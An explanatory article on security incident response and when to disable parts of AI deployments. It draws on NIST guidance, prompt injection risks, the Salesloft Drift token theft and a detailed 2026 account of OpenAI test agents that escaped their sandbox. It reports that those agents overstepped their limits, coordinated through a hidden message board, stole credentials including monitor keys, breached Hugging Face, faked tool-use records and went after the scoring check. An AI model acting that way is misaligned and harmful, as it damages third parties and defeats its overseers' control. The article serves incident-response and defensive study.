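# Security breach detection as a trigger for disabling AI components

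## Security alerts, incident response and the parts of an AI deployment

When an organisation finds signs that an attacker has got into its computer systems, it may switch off the affected part before it knows exactly what happened. Security teams have long done this with laptops, servers and user accounts. Companies now give AI models access to email, databases and payment systems, so they face the same decision about AI components. An AI component is any part of an AI deployment that staff can disable separately, such as a model, a tool the model uses or the account it logs in with. OpenAI faced this decision several times in 2026, after a series of security alerts. Detection and response methods come from computer security and mostly predate AI agents. How well they work for AI systems depends on how engineers build those systems and how an attacker can misuse them.

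An insurer might use an AI agent to handle claims. An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it use tools, accounts and files to carry out tasks. The insurer's agent reads customers' email, looks up their policies in a database and issues refunds. Suppose a monitoring tool reports that the agent has looked up four hundred customers in ten minutes, when it usually looks up about twenty. An attacker may be using the agent to steal customer data, or a storm may have led four hundred customers to file claims. Someone has to decide whether to leave the agent running, cut off its access to refunds or the database, or shut it down entirely.

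### From log to action

The report goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the SOC as the focal point of an organisation's security operations. Its staff include analysts, incident responders and security engineers. Large organisations may run their own SOC, and smaller ones may hire an outside firm.

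A SOC works mainly from logs, the running records that computer systems keep of logins, file changes, database queries and payments. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) calls any such occurrence an "event". Most events are harmless, but some have harmful consequences and need further analysis to determine whether they amount to an incident. The US statute that the paper quotes defines an incident as something that endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break the law or the organisation's security rules.

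No team could read all these logs by hand, so a security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers them in one place and searches them for patterns. Such systems collect, aggregate and correlate log data, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025). Correlation is the most useful of these functions. At the insurer, the mail log shows a message from a customer, the database log shows a query and the payment log shows a refund, and each entry looks normal by itself. A SIEM rule can link the three entries and raise an alert if the refund goes to a bank account that the customer added only minutes earlier.

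An alert is a notice of a possible attack, and it may be false. Nelson and colleagues note that anomalies can have innocent causes. They recommend tuning the monitoring until false positives and false negatives fall to acceptable levels, but give no figure. An analyst therefore checks whether an incident has really occurred, then estimates how severe it is and how fast the team must act. The guide advises ranking incidents rather than handling them in order of arrival. It suggests such factors as the importance of the system, the data at stake, how far the attack has progressed and how hard recovery would be. At the insurer, an attacker who has so far read one policy would rank below one who is already drawing refunds.

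Other tools help the SOC act on alerts faster. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on laptops and servers, records what programs do, and lets the SOC remotely stop a program or disconnect the machine from the network. Its logs go to the SIEM. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run a prepared sequence of steps when a given alert arrives, such as opening a ticket and locking an account. CyberMaterial's *New CISA SIEM and SOAR Cyber Guide Released*, a news brief on official guidance from 2025, says that SIEM rules detect unusual activity and SOAR platforms automate the response.

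Some containment can be fully automated. Nelson and colleagues give the examples of quarantining malware, moving a compromised computer to an isolated network and halting an infected container (a package in which a program runs apart from others). They also recommend that human responders be able to choose such actions themselves. ASD's ACSC's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre, lists the risks of automation among the challenges of these platforms. One such risk appears in the insurer's case, where a rule that locked any account making an unusual number of lookups would have stopped the claims agent on the day of the storm, when customers most needed it.

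### The incident response cycle

The guide by Nelson and colleagues is Revision 3 of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, published in April 2025. The previous revision, from 2012, presented incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually dealt with them in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery can take weeks or months.

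Revision 3 therefore spreads the work over the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing work such as setting policy, understanding the organisation's risks and maintaining safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. Lessons feed back into all six functions as soon as someone learns them.

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, applies the same functions to AI. Govern includes deciding who may put new model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) into production. Identify includes an inventory of datasets, models and prompts. Respond includes swapping the model for a safe earlier copy, limiting access and revoking leaked keys.

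Disabling an AI component belongs mainly to Respond, and within it to containment, which stops harm from spreading before anyone has removed its cause. Eradication then removes the cause, for example by deleting malware or closing breached accounts, and recovery restores normal operation. Nelson and colleagues ask teams to consider how long a containment measure should last, since a team may have to remove an emergency workaround within hours but may keep another measure permanently. They also note that shutting an attacker out quickly prevents the team from watching what the attacker does, although waiting gives the attacker time to reach other systems.

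### The parts of an AI deployment

A security team that wants to switch off an AI system can choose among several parts. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework divides an agent into ten components and treats identity and network controls as separate layers. A shorter list is enough for deciding what to disable.

| Part | What it does | In the insurer's claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including plans and requests to use a tool | A large language model |
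| Surrounding software | Feeds the model its inputs, reads its outputs and carries out its requests | The program that passes each email to the model and acts on the answer |
| Tools | Let the agent act on other systems | Mail reader, database query, refund function |
| Credentials | Prove to other systems that the agent has permission | Mailbox login, database account, payment key |
| Memory | Keeps information from earlier tasks | Notes on open claims |
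| Data sources | Supply the text and records that the model reads | Incoming email, policy documents, customer records |
| Gateway | Checks traffic between the agent and other systems, and can block it | A checkpoint for every query and refund request |

A language model by itself only produces text. To issue a refund, the insurer's model writes a request in an agreed format. The surrounding software reads the request, attaches the payment key and sends it through the gateway to the payment system. The refund fails if any of these parts is missing, so staff can stop refunds in several places without changing the model. They can also disable the wrong part, because an agent without the refund function can still read the customer database and write to anyone who emails it.

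### How a compromised agent differs from a compromised server

An attacker who takes over an ordinary server usually leaves traces that security tools look for, such as a malicious program, a changed setting or a login from an unfamiliar place. In a post on incident response for AI, Microsoft says that traditional monitoring covers network traffic, authentication events, file changes and program execution.

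A hijacked agent may leave none of these traces, because the attacker can redirect it with text. The Coalition for Secure AI defines prompt injection as manipulating a model's inputs to get around its safeguards or alter the system's behaviour. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in material that the model will later read. This works because the insurer's instructions and the body of a customer's email both reach the model as text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which text it should obey. An email to the claims address can therefore contain instructions for the agent alongside an ordinary complaint, and the agent may follow them.

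The agent's next actions look legitimate from outside. It logs in with its own valid account, from its usual machine, and calls the same database and payment system it calls every day. Stolen credentials are an old problem, and Nelson and colleagues already tell organisations to watch for unauthorised use of them. Here, though, the agent is the rightful holder of the credentials and is using them for someone else's purpose.

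The evidence is in the content of the agent's work: which email came before the refund, which records the agent read, and what it wrote and to whom. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends logging the model's input and output text, the documents it retrieves and each tool call, with an identifier that links the records from each session. Microsoft reports that many organisations have not yet equipped their AI systems to record signals like these. Strong privacy defaults, such as minimal logging and short retention, also leave investigators with less evidence.

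Repairing a model is also less certain than repairing a server. On a server, responders trace the fault to a piece of code, patch it and confirm that the same input no longer causes trouble. A model may respond differently to the same prompt the next time, so one clean test is weak evidence that the fix worked. According to Microsoft, the cause may also be a combination of training data, retrieved text and the user's context rather than a single defect.

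A team may have to act sooner with an AI system than with a server, and on weaker evidence. Microsoft advises containment before investigation, which for AI may mean disabling a feature or limiting access while responders work out the scope, because a faulty system can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees one. The post deals mostly with harmful content, but speed matters at least as much for an agent that pays out money. But an analyst who sees only valid logins and ordinary-looking refunds has little evidence to distinguish an attack from a busy day.

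### Automatic disabling before AI agents

The idea that a detected violation should switch a system off is older than AI agents. STIG Viewer's *Application Security Requirements Guide* (2011), an online copy of a US defence rulebook, required incident response applications to include a configurable way to disable a system automatically if any violation on the organisation's list was detected. The explanation under the rule instead described authorised personnel disabling the system if the organisation judged this warranted. The entry did not explain how the automatic shutdown and the human decision fitted together.

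Products did not always comply. STIG Viewer's *VMware ESXi v5 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2013) recorded as a permanent finding that ESXi 5, software for running many virtual computers on one machine, did not support the automation.

The same requirement appears in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue as control IR-4(5), "Automatic Disabling of System". In Release 5.1, NIST asks organisations to "implement a configurable capability to automatically disable the system" on detecting security violations from a list that each organisation defines. The examples in the accompanying discussion include attacks that have damaged the system's integrity or carried information out of the organisation. They also include serious software errors that could disrupt the organisation's work or endanger people, so the trigger need not involve an attacker.

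The same discussion opens with a caution that organisations should consider whether automatic disabling conflicts with their requirements for continuity of operations, which means keeping essential work going during an incident. A neighbouring control, IR-4(3), also addresses continuity. It calls for organisations to choose in advance how they will respond to each class of incident, and the options include orderly degradation, full shutdown and a return to manual operation. Neither control specifies whether continuity or automatic disabling should take priority. For the insurer, some employees must still be able to process claims by hand before a detection rule is allowed to switch off the agent.

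IR-4(5) also appears to be optional. NIST Mapper, a third-party index, lists it in none of NIST's baselines, the minimum sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. The index places IR-4(1), which covers automated support for incident handling, in the moderate and high baselines. A related control, SI-7(5), requires an automatic shutdown, a restart or another chosen safeguard when a system discovers an integrity violation, such as an unauthorised change to its software. Cloudaware's *SI-7(5) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity* lists this control under FedRAMP High, the strictest set of requirements for cloud services that US agencies use. One plausible reason for the difference is that a system can check whether a file matches its approved version, whereas many other signs of a breach call for judgement.

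The catalogue also allows for stopping part of a system. Under CM-8(3), an organisation that detects unauthorised hardware or software can disable that component's network access, isolate it or notify the responsible staff. This is closer to what an AI deployment needs, but it concerns unauthorised components, and the insurer's agent is approved.

NIST has begun to adapt the catalogue to AI through *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to select and adjust the controls for different kinds of AI system. The project took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As of 20 October 2026, the project page still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. Until the overlays for those systems appear, an insurer that adopts IR-4(5) has to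 decide for itself which violations belong on its list, and whether "the system" means the refund function, the agent or the model behind it.

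## Security alerts at OpenAI in 2026 and what was stopped after each

On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after getting out of their test environment during tests of hacking ability. Security tools had already raised two alerts about the agents' activity, on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI staff left the test running after the first alert and let testing resume two days after the second. A third alert, on 19 July, led to a lasting shutdown, which grew over ten days from one test to a family of models.

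Most of the public evidence about these decisions comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, so the company is largely describing its own conduct. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated part of the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did, but not OpenAI's safeguards or response.

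### The test and the message board

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve a hidden text, known as the flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct route to the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

Agents sometimes need extra software, so the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. OpenAI ran its own copy. Many agents shared one login for it, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could all read and write there. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. More notes followed, and Artifactory became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them use Artifactory to fetch material from the internet.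 An internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report.

ExploitGym gave agents more reason to look for such detours. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of those may be impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. During the July incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were from the unsolved group.

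### The alerts of 27 June and 5 July

On 27 June a monitoring tool reported a port sweep inside OpenAI's research network. In a port sweep, a program tries the same kind of connection on many machines to see which answer. Network administrators run port sweeps too, but intruders use them to find their next target. Responders traced this one to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

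OpenAI does not explain that advice. The responders already had evidence that the agents had gone beyond the test, because each agent's task was to break one assigned program, which did not include passing messages to other agents or moving through the network. The alert may still have looked harmless, since a test that asks agents to attack software produces traffic that looks like an attack. The responders apparently did not know how far the agents had gone. The evening before, agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. Over the following week, they installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service.

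The agents' traffic eventually overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, responders this time found an unauthorised account, add-ons that could run commands, and altered settings, which together showed an administrator-level compromise. OpenAI took the service offline the same day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy was running about five and a half hours after staff opened the incident. OpenAI also stopped giving new workloads the shared login and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators.

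This repair quickly and sensibly fixed the flaw that staff had found, but it treated the package service as the compromised part, and the agents that had broken into it were still available for testing. OpenAI let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. The earliest transcripts METR saw from the new runs start at about 21:00 UTC that day. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again through Artifactory. Later that day they rebuilt the message board, which the repair had wiped as a side effect.

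The leaders of the July response decided whether testing could restart, but according to OpenAI they did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. One team had seen the board in May, and responders had come across it again on 27 June. If the leaders had known about it, they might have kept the agents off until they had cut every shared channel. OpenAI now accepts that it missed early signals. It wrote in the technical report that these signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post of the same day that they "should" have.

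### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early on 11 July, a Saturday, agents combined exposed logins with flaws in Hugging Face's software to read secrets from one of its servers. By the afternoon they were running their own commands there. They then went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. In all, they ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's list of key events includes no OpenAI alert between 5 and 19 July.

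METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as a search for solutions to the test, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. A published description of ExploitGym had led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI had never switched on, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. Responders therefore could not have relied on the agents to stop once they had the right answer.

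Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, without knowing whose agents were behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model separates likely attacks from daily noise in security signals. A correlation of several signals exposed the attack. SANS, a security training organisation, likewise describes the early reconnaissance as a series of low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation.

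The weekend seems to have slowed the response. The disclosure appeared on Thursday 16 July and dates the detection to "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July, two days after the agents first got in. Hugging Face also announced that it would now page a responder within minutes of a high-severity signal on any day of the week. This suggests that an earlier alert had not reached anyone promptly, although the disclosure does not give the length of the delay. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the company's later estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems.

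Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It closed the flaws they had used to enter, rebuilt the affected servers and revoked credentials. None of these steps required identifying the attacker, and on 16 July Hugging Face still did not know which model had driven the attack. During the investigation, commercial AI models unexpectedly refused to analyse the attack logs because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The team switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

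The attack had already slowed considerably by the time Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended them but does not know which, and OpenAI lists no stop for that date. If METR is right, this shutdown slowed the attack before either company's security team did. Hugging Face's records fit this account. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 recorded actions for 11 July, 3,892 for 12 July and 1,130 for 13 July.

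### From one test to a family of models

OpenAI stopped the test only after an alert about its own network. On 13 July, agents had stolen a key from Artifactory and used it to forge new administrator credentials. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool reported unusual requests from Artifactory's roles to the system that manages identities and permissions. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37.

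At 14:43, within those five and a half hours, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems. Some of these belonged to the monitoring tool's sensors. At 15:59 they took full control of a machine running Artifactory. At 17:34, three minutes before the first stops, agents captured a flag, solving the test's challenge. OpenAI reconstructed this sequence afterwards, and responders may not have seen each step as it happened.

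Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach affected its data. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service, and as a routine clean-up step they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at the outside service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, observes that OpenAI learned of its responsibility through the request to replace the credentials. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

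The stops widened over the following days.

| Date | Part of the deployment | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | The test | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs and disabling the test across the research environment |
| 20 July | The test, its network and its package service | Blocked all new ExploitGym runs, at first cut all outbound network access from the sandboxes, and removed Artifactory from them |
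| 23 July | The family of research models | Reported all its workloads shut down and locked the weights |
| 25 July | The main research model and models derived from it | Stopped all training and inference (the running of a trained model) |
| 29 July | One more checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, from the same family | Found it and shut it down |

OpenAI cites the link to ExploitGym as its evidence for the first step and the link to Hugging Face for the second. It names no new finding for the steps of 23 and 25 July, which it may have taken out of caution about what the same models could do elsewhere. Staff had reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July OpenAI stopped a little-used copy that was still available.

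The choice of what to stop mattered because the agents ran on more than one model. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells to customers. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model regained administrator rights over Artifactory with keys that earlier agents had left behind. Shutting down the main research model alone would not have stopped them. A block on ExploitGym applies to any model that takes the test, but it doesn't restrict that model when it works on other tasks.

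Outsiders could judge little of this at the time. On 29 July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page account with a short list from OpenAI, whose agents had done the damage. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face's first notice reported access to limited datasets and credentials while the company was still assessing the effects on customers, and considers that the right level of certainty for a first notice. Hugging Face published the detailed timeline eleven days later.

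### What better monitoring might have caught

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the agents much sooner, paging the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system checks a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these evaluations.

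OpenAI made that estimate itself, after the event. When its researchers reviewed past runs, they used what they had learned from the incident to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. OpenAI does not make clear how much the estimate depends on that tuning. It also gives no false alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless runs would have triggered a page to the same team that week.

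Paging staff would also have helped only if they had acted on the page. On 27 June, staff had an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule for responders may therefore matter as much as the monitor. Under it, responders should pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

METR and Redwood cannot settle the question, because the agreed scope excluded safeguards and OpenAI's investigation. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Nearly all of the about 1,300 agent transcripts they read date from 7 to 13 July, so the decisions of 27 June and 5 July and the response of 19 July have no independent check. Their evidence for that week is much stronger, and they also had a copy of the main message board. They read one earlier transcript, from the agent that OpenAI believes was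 the first to gain administrator rights on 26 June. In it, the agent comes across a message board, which supports OpenAI's statement that one existed before the July repair.

The two accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts OpenAI supplied, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. The two statements may refer to different logs or different runs, and METR describes the false entries as small tests. Even so, an analyst deciding on a shutdown from such a transcript could not assume that every line was accurate.

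METR describes the weaknesses of its investigation at length. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had far more text than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that no redaction affected its important conclusions except where the text notes it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral body with full access and editorial independence, as in transport accident investigations.

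### Later pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations from 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic found evidence after that disclosure that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the misconfigured evaluations to as early as April.

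Anthropic halted a whole category of testing, while OpenAI first stopped the active runs of a single test. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The timing suggests that another company's incident prompted the search, rather than an alert of Anthropic's own. If so, a SOC may need to examine its own agents after news of a breach elsewhere, even when its own tools have raised no alerts.

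OpenAI's next pause, announced in August, went beyond the models in the July incident. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, linked the pause to the July break-in. OpenAI also held back some work because of Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios reports that OpenAI first announced a pause after assessing Astra's hacking ability. An organisation can therefore stop an AI component because of what it might do, before any alert shows actual harmful behaviour. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

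The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes another incident that followed within a month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a DNS filter, which is meant to stop a system from looking up the addresses of unapproved websites, and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, it had also announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models.

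The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead tied the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Both may have contributed, but because the accounts differ, it is hard to tell which finding justified such a broad pause. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. As of 7 October 2026, there was no known public announcement that the pause had ended.

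## Which security findings justify disabling an AI component

A breach somewhere in an organisation does not by itself justify switching off its AI systems. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that a test was behind the activity and still saw no need to stop it. A SOC can decide in advance which findings, alone or in combination, should trigger a decision on whether to disable a component. Whether disabling is then justified depends on how the component contributes to the harm and what else the team could do.

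### Security breach or AI failure

A security trigger is evidence that a person, program or agent is gaining access or taking actions that nobody with authority has allowed. This includes OpenAI's agents, which used accounts and machines that were off limits, although no outside attacker directed them. It excludes mistakes that an agent makes within its permissions, unless someone caused them on purpose. For example, if the insurer's claims agent pays the same refund twice because it misread a policy, that is an AI failure but not a security trigger. It would be a trigger if the agent paid because a customer's email contained hidden instructions, since someone would have used the agent without permission.

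The Coalition for Secure AI's framework similarly separates performance failures, such as declining accuracy and harmful outputs, from security problems, such as poisoned training data and model theft. But its list of security incidents also includes agents that take unexpected actions, such as closing a curtain when a user says "thanks", which involves no breach.

The two kinds of problem are hard to separate partly because they can produce the same signal. The framework recommends watching for drift, a change over time in what a model receives or produces. An attacker can cause drift by poisoning the data, but so can customers who start writing about something new. For example, the claims agent's inputs would drift sharply after a storm.

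A team may therefore have to act before it knows which problem it has. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a company blog post, argues that agent incidents often have no attacker and that classifying one takes longer than stopping it. If refunds are running out of control, the insurer can switch off the refund function whether the cause is an intrusion or a faulty agent. The cause matters more afterward, because an intrusion also requires the team to replace any credentials the attacker may have copied and look for other ways in, while a faulty agent may only need correcting.

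### The argument for disabling

The step from "someone has breached our systems" to "disable the AI component" depends on three premises:

1. The component lies on a live path to harm.
2. Disabling the component cuts that path.
3. No narrower step would cut it.

A path to harm is the series of steps that leads from something an attacker controls to the damage. It is live if the attacker can still use it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, draws such paths as a graph. In one path, the model reads an attacker's web page and writes a harmful command, then a tool carries out the command and changes a file. The graph also marks the points where a defence could break the path.

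Responders can draw the same kind of path for their own systems. At the insurer, it might run from an email to the model, then to a refund request and a payment. Quarantining the email breaks the path at the start, and disabling the refund function breaks it near the end. Either step leaves more of the agent working than a full shutdown would.

A narrower step must also be available in time. A filter that takes a day to write is no substitute for a shutdown if the agent is paying out money now. The argument also depends on the finding being true, so a team still has to weigh how likely a false alarm is and how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do.

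Some narrower steps leave an agent running but limit what it can do alone. In August 2025 Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, began requiring human confirmation for several standard actions of its Agentforce agents, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* describe the change as a proactive measure against prompt injection. How much this helps depends on who confirms. If the agent asks the customer in the chat, the customer can refuse an action triggered by text someone else planted, but an attacker posing as the customer will agree to it.

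### Hard cases

The case for disabling an agent is strongest when it is already following an attacker's text and has a powerful tool. Even then, ending the session and holding back the email that carried the text may be enough without a full shutdown, since Dehghantanha classes injected prompts as lasting for a session. The team must also check for other copies of the email, because the next session could read one and follow it too. If nobody can tell which text caused the behaviour, the team has nothing specific to remove and should disable the agent or at least its dangerous tools.

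When a security control blocks a hijack attempt, the right response depends on where the block happened. If a filter removed the text before the model read it, that message can't hijack the agent. It is reasonable to block the sender, but disabling the agent would let attackers cause an outage just by sending such messages. If a gateway refused a refund that the model had requested, the model had already accepted the attacker's instruction, and the same session could still read customer records or send email. An alert that reads only "attack blocked" does not distinguish these cases, so the analyst has to check what the agent did after the text arrived.

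Poisoned documents and memory can be dangerous before anything visibly goes wrong. A false policy document may sit unused for weeks until the agent retrieves it for a claim. Disabling the agent prevents this only while the agent is off, and other agents may read the same document in the meantime. Removing the document therefore contains the harm better than a shutdown. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies, then quarantining the data source or, if the poison is in memory, resetting the memory and isolating sessions. If the team can't identify the bad documents, it can switch off document retrieval and let the agent handle only the claims that don't need it.

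When an agent is itself the intruder, its operator has a strong reason to stop it entirely, because an agent that has found a way around one barrier may look for another, as OpenAI's agents did after the repair of 5 July. The victim may not be able to stop the agent. Hugging Face, for example, did not run the agents attacking it, so it could only shut them out of its own systems.

If a breached laptop in an insurer's accounts department has no access to the company's AI claims agent, the security team can disconnect the laptop and leave the agent running. If the laptop belongs to an engineer who can edit the agent's instructions or read its payment key, the team should replace the key and check whether anyone has altered the agent. It may need to stop the agent until it has checked. The team can decide this quickly only if it already has a list of the people and machines that can reach each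 AI component.

### Stolen model weights

Disabling a model does little once an attacker has stolen its weights, because the copy works without the original. If the insurer had trained its own model and an attacker had copied it, switching the model off would stop the claims service, but the attacker could keep using the copy on a computer the insurer doesn't control.

While the theft is still going on, it can help to close the storage account or cut the connection that carries the files, and neither step requires shutting down the model. Someone can also steal a model without access to its files. The Coalition for Secure AI's definition of model theft includes reverse engineering, which means reproducing a model's behaviour. A thief may do this by sending the model many questions and collecting its answers, each of which adds to the copy. Unusually heavy use can be a sign of this, and the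 team can block the account or limit the number of questions.

A completed theft of a model's weights does not by itself justify disabling the deployed model. Further justification could come from evidence that the attacker changed the original weights while inside the storage system, or still holds credentials that reach the running service, because either could lead the deployed model to cause new harm. An attacker can also study the stolen copy in private to find inputs that get past the model's safeguards, then try them on the original. That risk is a good reason to reduce the deployed model's permissions and monitor it more closely, but a weak reason to shut it down fully without evidence of such an attack.

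### The Salesloft Drift breach

A theft in August 2025 tested these premises across hundreds of companies. Drift, from the sales software company Salesloft, provides an AI chat agent for companies' websites. It connects to those companies' customer record systems, often at Salesforce. To do this, it holds OAuth tokens, which let one application use another without a password.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025, an attacker got into the account where Salesloft stored its program code. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to at least 18 August, the attacker used these tokens to export large amounts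 of data from customers' Salesforce systems, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

Nothing in the published findings implicates the chat model in the theft. The attacker connected to Salesforce directly with the stolen tokens, so switching off the chat window on a customer's website would not have stopped the export. The customer, Salesloft or Salesforce needed to disable the tokens instead.

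| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft, with Salesforce | Revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce; Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store |
| 25 August | Cloudflare, a customer | Disabled its Drift user account and removed all Salesloft software |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce | Disabled the connection between Drift and Salesforce |
| 28 August, later that day | Salesforce | Disabled all other Salesloft connections as well |
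| 28 August (announced) | Google | Revoked the tokens of Drift Email and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Took Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce | Restored Salesloft's connections, except Drift's |
| 16 September | Salesloft | Brought Drift back online, with some connections still to follow |

The revocation on 20 August came too late for some customers. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, found that the attacker had first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August. On 17 August the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft did not notify Cloudflare until 23 August, when disabling Drift could only prevent further theft. The stolen text could also lead to further harm, because customers sometimes paste keys into support requests. Cloudflare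 found 104 of its own access tokens in the text and replaced them, although it saw no suspicious use of them.

The first stop was also too narrow. Salesloft initially said that the breach did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. According to CyberScoop, Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, so many of those connections could still have been open eight days after the first stop.

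Salesloft had also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce after the revocation. Reconnecting put new tokens into Drift before Mandiant had investigated how the attacker stole the old ones. Mandiant later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. Mandiant did not report any theft of the new tokens in its published summary, but Salesloft would have been safer keeping the connection closed until it knew the attacker had lost access to Drift's token storage.

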